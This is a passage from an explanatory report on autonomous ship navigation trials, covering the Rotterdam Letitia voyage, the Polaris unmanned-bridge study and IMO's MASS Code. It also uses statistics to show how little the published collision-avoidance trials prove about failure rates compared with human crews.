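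SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey boat that capsized in a busy waterway on its way back to port, with no other vessel involved. The marine team had warned of worsening weather, but the operator, under commercial pressure, extended the mission beyond the boat's planned weather limits. CHIRP notes that the operations team understood the risk but the commercial team did not. Simulating encounters with other ships would not have exposed this procedural failure.

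## Autonomous navigation on commercial ships and the rules for it

The uncrewed craft in those accidents were small boats. Large merchant ships already carry a crew, so navigation software can start by helping the crew. Most recent projects have aimed only to do that, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. For example, DNV has given type approval to a navigation support system from the Korean company Avikus, meaning DNV has checked the design against a set standard. Avikus's parent group, HD Hyundai, includes the system as standard equipment on the ships it builds.

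Press reports use "autonomous" for different arrangements. In a demonstration, engineers run the software for a limited time on a route they have chosen. In supervised use, the software steers on ordinary voyages while an officer watches and can take over. In unattended use, nobody is watching at that moment, so the software must handle an encounter itself or call somebody in time. An occasional wrong turn may be tolerable under supervision, if the officer notices it, but not when nobody is watching. In May 2026, IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though a growing number were in trials.

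### From terminal to terminal in Rotterdam

In June 2026, software steered the *Letitia*, an inland container vessel, through the port of Rotterdam. The ship is 135 metres long, sixteen times the length of the Telemetron, and carries up to 610 standard containers. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that, under automatic control throughout, it left its berth in the Amaliahaven, near the sea, sailed through Europoort and along the Nieuwe Waterweg, and docked in the Waalhaven. The voyage was part of MAGPIE, a European Union project on cleaner ports.

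Inland vessels often move containers between these terminals, so the route was realistic. Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Autonomous e-barge* mentions busy traffic, complex manoeuvres and changing river and tidal currents. A one-knot cross-current carries a vessel 31 metres sideways in a minute, nearly a quarter of the *Letitia*'s length. Leaving a quay, holding a course and docking in these conditions is a considerable achievement for the control software.

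Riviera's *Port of Rotterdam completes autonomous vessel pilot* calls the vessel "unmanned", but CINEA's *MAGPIE* states that the skipper remained on board. CINEA's account is more reliable because it is the EU agency that oversees the project. Whether a skipper was aboard matters legally because Dutch inland rules normally require a crew at all times. Exemptions have been possible since April 2025, and Workboat365's *Milestone Trial for Autonomous Vessel Conducted in the Port of Rotterdam* reports that the harbour master granted the first one to a different, uncrewed craft.

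The public evidence on collision avoidance is limited. Port of Rotterdam's *Demonstration of Autonomous e-barge operations*, an invitation to the 11 June event, promised to show collision avoidance alongside regular commercial traffic. Afterwards, The Maritime Executive reported that the system had detected other vessels and safely avoided them "where necessary". It did not report how many vessels the *Letitia* met, how close they came, what manoeuvres the software chose or whether the skipper intervened.

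"Where necessary" could mean that the ship gave way to other vessels many times or hardly at all. In a channel where vessels keep to their own side, a ship can complete a voyage without turning to avoid another, and smaller craft may have kept out of this ship's way because of its size. The voyage is therefore good evidence that software can take a large vessel from quay to quay in traffic, but nobody outside the project can tell how well the software avoids collisions.

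Three companies in the project, Alphatron Marine, Argonics and Argonav, are putting parts of the system into products that assist skippers. argoPositionPilot is already on sale for vessels with a fixed propeller and rudder. argoRadarPilot can display intentions, but as of June it did not yet have collision detection. The skipper remains responsible and can intervene at any moment, so the first commercial use of the system is supervised.

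### An empty bridge in mid-ocean

A Korean project will study how an ore carrier could sail with nobody on the bridge during the deep-sea part of a voyage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes the agreement between Avikus, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). The ship belongs to Polaris and can load 325,000 tonnes.

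The bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The partners have not yet published those conditions, which the study is meant to work out. Polaris will use data from its ships, including crew response times, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Avikus will define the navigation system's tasks and technical requirements, the shipbuilder will identify changes to the ship, and ABS will look for conflicts with existing rules.

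The agreement is for a concept study that ends in a technical publication, not a trial at sea, although The Maritime Executive calls the project a test. The co-chief executive of Avikus, which hopes to sell the system, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under IMO's new rules.

Light traffic makes the open ocean a sensible place to start, but it is still difficult to alert an officer early enough to respond. Suppose the officer needs 10 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Salter, who took part in the MAXCMAS simulations, judges that most mariners on a ship of about 200 metres would turn at least 12 minutes before the closest approach. The alarm would then have to sound 22 minutes before the closest approach, when two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would be 11 nautical miles apart.

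Large ships with AIS may be detectable at that distance, but small craft often are not. If the ore carrier's sensors first detect a yacht 4 miles ahead, and the two are closing at 20 knots, they will meet in 12 minutes. The officer takes charge with 2 minutes left, when the yacht is two-thirds of a mile away. The software therefore has to make the first manoeuvre, so a ship with an empty bridge still needs sound automatic avoidance, even with a crew on call.

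The study needs data on how quickly somebody can get from a cabin to the bridge at night. Polaris's data may not include this, because records of ordinary watches cover officers who were already on the bridge. As with the Mayflower, uneventful ocean passages would also provide little evidence of how the software handles a difficult encounter.

### A naval demonstration, a port trial and a certificate

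HD Hyundai is also developing naval vessels with the American defence company Anduril. In October 2026 The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reported a demonstration off Long Beach, California, that lasted about three and a half hours. The vessel was a 368-ton offshore support ship that the US Navy once operated. HD Hyundai's navigation software ran together with Anduril's Lattice, and control stations on shore monitored the ship. The US and South Korean navies and ABS took part.

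The companies say the ship navigated autonomously, accepted changes of mission, coordinated with other vessels and responded to system failures. Their list does not include avoiding other traffic. The response to failures would be the most interesting result, because the boats that reportedly idled during the Navy's exercise in May 2025 relied on Lattice, but the companies' summary does not specify which failures they staged or what the ship did. They also call this the first demonstration of autonomous ship technology in US waters. That can be true only in a narrow sense, since Woerner's boats were avoiding one another on the Charles River more than a decade earlier.

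Singapore has planned trials but has no results yet. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reported in August that the port authority and Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, would run trials in the port's waters. At the same event, the authorities announced a confidential scheme for reporting near misses. If the scheme covers the trials, it could collect evidence that demonstrations seldom provide, although confidentiality may limit what outsiders learn.

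A certificate can give buyers more assurance than a demonstration, but only if they know what the certifier tested. In August the Indian company Accurate Industrial Controls announced that the Indian Register of Shipping, a classification society, had certified its collision avoidance software after sea trials off Karwar on a 13-metre workboat. The company's announcement, published in The Maritime Executive as *Autonomy Firm Accurate Unveils Workboat With Collision Avoidance Software*, gives the certificate's designation, AUTN 4-R(N), and describes the certification as in line with "specific" COLREGs rules. It does not name those rules when describing the certificate, and it does not describe the encounters in the trials. Accurate nevertheless advertises boats that can replace crews and patrol around the clock.

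Even a detailed certificate from one classification society would be hard to compare with another's. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice-president of ABS, which reviews such systems, writes that the industry lacks a common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation. DNV's 55 standard scenarios could provide part of one if other societies adopted them. Kei recommends combining standardised virtual tests with trials on the water, and warns that too little work has gone into how people supervise these systems and step in.

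### What the MASS Code requires of navigation software

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the organization's first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code took effect on 1 July, but governments can choose whether to apply it. It is "goal-based", meaning it sets out what a system must achieve and leaves the method to the designer.

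The Code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. Among the projects of 2026, it most clearly applies to Polaris's ore carrier. It doesn't cover naval vessels or passenger ferries. SOLAS is for seagoing ships on international voyages, so the Code doesn't cover inland vessels such as the *Letitia* either. IMO only invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to ships below 500 gross tonnage, which include most of the boats in the research trials.

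The Code also covers ships that are only partly autonomous. It divides navigation into four functions: voyage planning, awareness of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Software may perform any of these while people perform the rest, and the requirements for each function apply only if it is autonomous or remotely operated.

An autonomous ship must comply with the COLREGs and has no "privilege over conventional ships". Its navigation system should continuously monitor the surroundings and predict how the situation will develop. Decisions to change course or speed should be timely, based on a risk assessment, and within safe operating limits. The chosen action should not create another intolerable risk, for example by sending the ship towards a third vessel or a shoal.

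The Code does not define "timely" in minutes, just as the COLREGs do not define "early", and it sets no minimum passing distance. This fits Porathe's view that such figures belong in the algorithms, but the government of the ship's flag state still has to approve them.

The Code is stricter about where and when the software may operate. Each ship needs an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions in which it can sail safely, including area, weather, visibility and traffic. One example in the Code is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Six miles might be too short a distance for an unmanned bridge, because two ships closing at 30 knots cover it in 12 minutes. An officer who needed 10 minutes to respond would again have 2 minutes left before the ships met.

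If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and tested in advance. The fallback must protect other ships as well as the ship itself. Stopping may not be enough, as the collision with the stalled drone boat off California showed. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need several independent fallbacks, such as stopping in open water and holding its position in a channel.

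### A master for every ship

One human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, however much the software does. The master may work from a control centre on shore, but if anybody is on board, the master must be on board too. IMO also calls for a simple override for the navigation system that works independently of it and gives immediate control.

These provisions are difficult to reconcile with an empty bridge. The Code requires the responsible crew or remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over without risk to the task, and to have ample time and enough information to understand the situation first. An officer asleep in a cabin has neither the time nor the information until the alarm sounds. An immediate override is of little use when the nearest person is several minutes away.

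The Code allows people on shore to keep watch, so a control centre could monitor the ore carrier while its bridge is empty. The ship would then be remotely supervised rather than unattended, which would reduce the intended labour savings. Alternatively, the partners could argue that the software alone gives ample warning. The Code does not specify which of these is acceptable, and ABS will have to address the question when it compares the concept with existing rules. Rule 5 of the COLREGs also still requires a lookout.

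Remote supervision has its own weakness, as the Lake Erie collision showed. Under the Code, watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep operators attentive. A government may also have to reconsider its approval if a control centre adds a second ship.

### Proof before a certificate

To get a certificate, a company first describes what the ship will do and assesses the risks. It then agrees with the flag state on a plan for testing the software and the whole ship. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, inputs that arrive at the wrong time, and the response to faults. Woerner's overloaded program and the Trondheim ferry's lost camera images were failures of this kind.

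A ship may start operating under a provisional certificate before its full-scale test, if its individual systems have passed their tests and the government has accepted the results of any simulation. The certificate limits the ship to a stated area and period. IMO recommends model tests or simulations before the full-scale test, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing".

That is a sound rule, since trials on the water can expose faults that simulators miss, as they did with the small Swedish boats. But an autonomous ship must be shown to meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A few dozen full-scale encounters cannot show that, so most of the evidence on rare failures will still have to come from simulation. The Code does not specify how many encounters either kind of test should include.

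This leaves much to the flag state, which has to agree on the pass criteria with the applicant. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records a warning that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Two governments could reasonably set different passing distances, and a government with little expertise might simply accept the distance the applicant proposes.

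The Code also requires software to be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes. Developers of learned guidance may struggle to meet this requirement if governments read it strictly. Major software changes require a new survey of the ship, so under the Code the Mayflower's team might have needed one when it updated the control program at sea.

Ships must keep records for at least 30 days that are detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and must give them to the flag state or accident investigators on request. After a collision, these records could show whether sensing or guidance failed. Outsiders still do not know this about the drone boats off California. Companies do not have to publish the records, and the owner may delete those of a near miss if nobody asks for them within 30 days.

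### The path to a mandatory code

IMO plans to make the Code binding through a new chapter of SOLAS. Its timetable has these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Voluntary code takes effect |
| December 2026 | Committee begins to design an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Drafting of the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for the entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and agreed that it might have to revisit the adoption date. IMO's report also includes the objection that meeting the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

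Governments also disagree about access to their waters. IMO's resolution urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with the Code, but one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into waters under its jurisdiction. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that a technical committee adopted the Code, and raises the question of how the Code fits with the law of the sea. A shipowner with a valid certificate may therefore have to negotiate with the countries along the route.

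The experience-building phase is supposed to supply evidence for the mandatory rules, but in May the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea asked for standardised data. The group due to meet in December had draft instructions to design a reporting template and a data repository.

If that template requires shipowners to report each encounter, its closest distance and every human intervention, governments could calculate the failure rates that the 2026 demonstrations did not provide. Governments will learn little about collision avoidance if the template mainly covers whether the Code was practical to apply.

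There may not be many reports in either case. The framework could not be ready before December 2026, and drafting is due in 2028, which leaves one to two years of experience to draw on. Few ships will contribute, since Japan's current programme, one of the larger ones, uses four vessels and two control centres.

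## What the trials show when set side by side

Until shipowners report their encounters to governments, published trials are the only evidence of how often collision avoidance fails. A 2019 trial on the crew boat *SeaZip 3* is among the best documented by number of encounters. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Collision Avoidance Tested Using Damen Crew Boat* reports 11 scenarios with two other ships, which were 30 and 66 metres long according to MarineLink.

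In the table, "n.p." (not published) means that a full article does not give the information. A dash means that an abstract or press report does not give it, though a longer account may.

| Trial | Own ship | Guidance | Source of target data | Targets | Encounters | Closest distance | Human intervention | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT kayaks, Benjamin and colleagues | Kayak | Interval programming | Positions sent by Wi-Fi | 1 real | 2 shown | n.p. | n.p. | None |
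| Charles River, Woerner | Small boats | Interval programming | Shared positions | Real | Over 6,150 | – | – | – |
| Lisbon lake, Perera and colleagues | 2.59 m | Fuzzy rules, Bayesian network | Simulator | Virtual | "Several" | – | – | – |
| Telemetron, May 2017, Eriksen and colleagues | 8.45 m | Dynamic window | Radar | Real | – | – | – | Plan kept changing |
| Telemetron, October 2017, Eriksen and colleagues | 8.45 m | Branching-course MPC | Radar, AIS in one run | 1 real | 7 | 100.8 m | None for two stray vessels | Wrong-side turn, mark taken for a vessel, lost track |
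| Telemetron, 2018, Eriksen and Breivik | 8.45 m | Revised branching-course MPC | Radar | 1 real | 3 | 76.1 m | n.p. | Zigzags, overshot turns |
| Telemetron, two targets, Kufoalor and colleagues | 8.45 m | Scenario-based MPC | Radar | 2 real | 3 | n.p. | n.p. | One tug tracked as two |
| North Sea, *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* | – | MPC | AIS | Real | – | – | – | Some unexpected behaviour |
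| *SeaZip 3*, The Maritime Executive | 26 m | – | – | 2 real | 11 | – | – | – |
| ColAv_GA, Fiskin and colleagues | 8.45 m | Genetic algorithm | Supplied by the team | Virtual, then real | 4 | n.p. | n.p. | Detour 14% too short |
| MAXCMAS at sea | 11 m | Particle swarm | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| milliAmpere 2, Helgesen and colleagues | 8.65 m | Speed changes on a fixed path | Cameras | 1 real | 6 crossings | Only in graphs | n.p. | Late stop, false track, lost images |
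| AIS with radar, Hem and colleagues | 6 m | – | Radar and AIS | 2 real | – | – | – | – |
| Rostock, Eisenblätter | 52 m and 3.44 m | Central planner | Positions sent by phone network | 2 real, 1 simulated | 1 | 55 m | Operator aboard | Strayed 11.4 m from route |
| *Sim2Sea*, Cui and colleagues | 17 tons | Learned policy | AIS | Real traffic, virtual obstacles | n.p. | n.p. | n.p. | Reduced versions swung or collided |
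| *Letitia*, Rotterdam | 135 m | – | – | Real traffic | – | – | – | – |

Nine of the 16 trials have a published number of encounters. Woerner's trial had thousands, and the other eight had 37 in total. Only three have a numerical closest distance, and the column for human intervention is nearly empty.

### Similar faults, different tests

Noisy, lost, duplicate or false tracks caused trouble in at least four of the trials with radar or cameras. Trials in which the target was virtual or sent its own position mostly avoided these faults, so a clean result there is not evidence that the vessel's guidance is better than the Telemetron's.

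Most of the teams also knew what the target would do. According to the review *Ship Autonomous Collision-Avoidance Strategies*, most experiments assume that target ships keep their speed or obey the COLREGs. The weather was often manageable too. The Rostock protocol ruled out winds of 8 metres per second or more, and Fiskin and colleagues recorded at most 4.2 metres per second. The milliAmpere 2 crossed its canal in snow and weak light, but the canal is sheltered from waves.

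The closest passing distances cannot be ranked, because the boats had different amounts of room. The *Telemetron*'s closest pass in October 2017 was 12 times its length, which for a 170-metre tanker would be about 2 kilometres. In Rostock, the 52-metre *Deneb* passed a simulated vessel at less than twice its length, but a central computer had planned both routes.

In most of the trials, the developers chose the encounters and judged the results. Deltares set the challenge in the North Sea. *First ever autonomous vessel trials held in the North Sea* (de Jong and van Heel, 2019) reports that MARIN wrote the scenarios for the *SeaZip 3* trial and tried them first in its bridge simulator. This makes the trial a fairer test than most, but according to MarineLink, the navigation system had passed another test two months earlier, so it may have handled similar encounters before.

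### What reaches print

Few avoidance programs are tested on the water. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 86 included simulation tests with between 1 and 12 scenarios, three included tests on a real or model boat, and 43 included no tests. The count of three boat tests is too low for the whole field, since trials on the Telemetron alone led to more than three articles in that decade. The search included only papers that mentioned machine learning or optimisation in the title, abstract or keywords.

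A team whose boat fails early will probably fix the software before writing about it, so published trials tend to describe programs that had already worked at least once. The report on the May 2017 trial is a useful exception because it describes the fault that made the team abandon the method.

Teams can also choose which runs from a trial to report. Benjamin and colleagues showed one representative run of each encounter, and the seven runs in Eriksen and colleagues' October 2017 article may not be all the runs the boat made. If a program fails in 30% of encounters, it has only an 8% chance of succeeding in seven in a row. But if a team runs ten and shows the best seven, the chance that all seven are successes is 65%. Nothing suggests that Eriksen and colleagues did this, and they included a run that broke Rule 14. Still, to judge how reliable a program is, readers need to know how many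 runs were made as well as how many were shown.

Companies often publish a conclusion without either number. In Baird Maritime's *Autonomous ships project proves relevance of collision avoidance rules*, a manager at Atlas Elektronik UK says the MAXCMAS sea trials showed that an uncrewed vessel can decide what to do when a give-way vessel fails to act. That is one of the hardest tasks under the COLREGs, but a single success would make the statement true.

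### How much seven encounters can rule out

Suppose every encounter has the same probability p of ending in a failure, and no encounter affects the next. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The seven encounters in October 2017 produced no collisions, which puts the upper limit on the collision rate at 35%. A program that collided in a third of its encounters would still have a 6% chance of completing seven without a collision. The true rate may be far lower, but seven encounters alone are too few to show that.

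The limit is 39% for six encounters and 24% for 11. Even if none of the 37 encounters in the eight smaller trials ended in a collision, the limit would still be 8%. That figure would apply only if the same program had steered in every trial, but each trial used a different program or version.

If a program completes n encounters without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 encounters if there are no failures, or about 4,700 if there is one.

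The results also depend on how failure is defined. Rules 13 to 15 applied to six of the October runs, and Eriksen and colleagues counted one that broke them. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of rule-breaking is 0.4% to 64%.

Near misses, which Woerner and colleagues' safety score also penalises, are more common than collisions, so a team can measure them with fewer runs. A team needs 300 encounters without a near miss to show that fewer than 1 in 100 ends in one. But the trials do not show how many near misses a program has for every collision.

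### Why real encounters break the formula

Runs in the same trial are rarely independent because they usually share the same boat, target, day's weather and software settings. If the radar detects the target well in the first run, it will probably do so in the next six, so the seven runs provide less information than the seven independent runs the formula assumes.

Woerner's encounters were also not independent of one another, because each pair of boats in a situation counted as a separate encounter. If every situation involved ten pairs, the 6,150 encounters would come from only 615 situations. With no collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate would then be about 0.5% instead of 0.05%.

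Encounters also differ in difficulty. This would not matter if a trial drew them at random from the traffic the ship will meet, since the sample would contain hard cases in the right proportion. Suppose 99% of encounters are easy and never go wrong, while the other 1% go wrong one time in ten. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. A team that stages 3,000 easy encounters will see no failures and could wrongly conclude that the rate is lower.

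The mix of encounters in real traffic can be very different from that in a test programme. *AIS-based Collision Avoidance Behaviour Assessment* (2025), from the German maritime research centre Fraunhofer CML, counts 305 encounters for the crewed ship *Maersk Brownsville* in 2023. A second Fraunhofer CML assessment counts 120 for the *Weser Stahl*. Of these 425 encounters, 395 were overtaking and none was head-on, whereas three of the Telemetron's seven runs were head-on and only one was overtaking. The absence of head-on encounters may be due to one-way traffic lanes or to a narrow definition of "head-on" in the software. Either way, success in the October runs is little evidence of performance in overtaking, the type of encounter these two ships had most often.

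Poor visibility also raises the risk of collision. IALA's *Causation Probabilities from Literature*, from the international body for marine aids to navigation, cites collision figures for waters where visibility falls below 1 kilometre about 3% of the time. It also cites a suggestion to double those figures where visibility is that poor 3% to 10% of the time, and to multiply them by eight where it is that poor 10% to 30% of the time. These factors are for crewed ships. Software may need different ones, especially if it relies on cameras, and a team cannot measure them if it tests only in clear weather.

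The outcome of an encounter also depends on the other crew. *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, a study of Puget Sound in the north-western United States, found that ferries passed each other starboard to starboard, contrary to Rule 14, without any close encounters. The captains and local pilots may know one another's habits. A newcomer that turned to starboard, as the rule requires, could surprise them, so a failure rate measured in the Trondheimsfjord might not apply in Puget Sound.

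Finally, a record of failure-free encounters applies only to the software version and settings that produced it. In simulations by Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, changing a few settings made an avoidance program take different actions. At the *Maersk Brownsville*'s rate of encounters, a single ship would need almost ten years to collect 3,000, and few developers would leave their program unchanged for that long.

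### The missing human baseline

A failure rate for software is more informative when compared with the rate for crews, which is also hard to obtain. Collisions appear in accident records, but crews do not normally report encounters that end safely, so researchers estimate the number of encounters with a model. In 1974 MacDuff calculated how many collisions would occur in the Dover Strait if ships were positioned at random across the channel and took no action to avoid each other. Dividing the actual number of collisions by this figure gives the "causation probability", the share of would-be collisions that crews fail to prevent.

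IALA's *Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis* gives MacDuff's probabilities as 1 in 10,000 for crossings and 5 in 10,000 for head-on encounters. IALA's own risk program uses 1.3 in 10,000 for crossings and 0.5 for head-on encounters, values inspired by Fujii's work on Japanese traffic. IALA's *Predicting Collision Frequencies* puts Fujii's estimates from collision statistics at 1.2 and 0.49 in 10,000. MacDuff's head-on figure is ten times the one in IALA's program. Part of the difference may come from the models, since a more realistic spread of ships across the channel changes the number of would-be collisions and therefore the probability.

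Taken at face value, 1.3 in 10,000 is a demanding standard. Trials would need about 23,000 crossings without a collision to show at 95% confidence that software has a lower rate. The standard may be even higher for ferries. Fujii found that passenger ferries had fewer collisions than ordinary merchant ships, and IALA attributes this to their navigators' local knowledge and to having two navigators on the bridge.

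However, these figures cover encounters in which neither crew prevented the collision. In many of the trials the target never gave way, so own ship had to prevent the collision alone. If two crews failed independently and equally often, each would have to fail in about 1.1% of encounters for both to fail in roughly 1.3 in 10,000. Fog or heavy traffic can hamper both crews at once, which would make each crew's failure rate lower than 1.1%. On this rough estimate, a program facing an unresponsive target would need at least 260 failure-free encounters to show that it does better than one crew. A well-funded trial could run that many, but none of the eight smaller trials came close to that number.

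AIS data show more directly how crews behave. Fraunhofer CML attributes five breaches of the rules to the *Maersk Brownsville* and none to the *Weser Stahl*. It also lists two near misses in 425 encounters, both for the *Maersk Brownsville*, a rate of about 0.5% with a 95% range from 0.06% to 1.7%. Two ships cannot represent the world's fleet, and the rate depends on how the analyst defines a near miss. MARIN's *Detection of hazardous encounters at the North Sea from AIS data* ranked a month of traffic at a busy North Sea junction by danger, and many normal encounters ranked as high as the hazardous ones.

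Crews do not always make the manoeuvres that evaluators expect of software. In *Maritime Traffic Situations in Bornholmsgat*, Olindersson, Janson and Dahlman found 421 situations in 24 hours in which ships in a Baltic traffic lane passed within 1.5 nautical miles of each other. Compliance with the COLREGs seemed good, but the average avoiding action was smaller than recommended. *Ship behavior during encounters in ports and waterways based on AIS data* found that about 14% of overtaking ships in the port of Rotterdam took no evasive action, though some may already have been on a safe course. A formula that deducts marks for any turn below 30 degrees could fail software for doing what many officers do, so a fair comparison would score software and officers with the same settings.

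The accident records also have gaps. Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala cite earlier comparisons of two databases covering the Gulf of Finland, which found some accidents missing from one or the other. Missing collisions make crews look safer than they are. Safety operators can make autonomous systems look safer in the same way, because a collision prevented by a takeover isn't counted, and most of the articles do not say whether a takeover occurred.

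Gil, Poczęta and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward Using Fuzzy Grey Cognitive Maps in Manned and Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that no method had settled whether autonomous ships would be safer. They attribute this to a lack of operating data, because the ships were still prototypes in late 2024. They asked experienced officers and researchers to judge what affects the chance of avoiding a collision, and the answers differed more between the stages of an encounter than between crewed and autonomous ships. These are informed opinions, but autonomous ships had hardly begun to operate when the respondents judged them.

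The 2026 demonstrations have not filled the gap. The override log for the Lavik–Oppedal ferries may help, but to calculate a failure rate from it, analysts would also have to count the encounters and determine which overrides prevented a collision. AIS could provide much of the encounter count, as it did for the *Maersk Brownsville*, although it would miss boats without a transponder. Analysts could then apply the same definitions to crew-steered and software-steered ferries on the same route.
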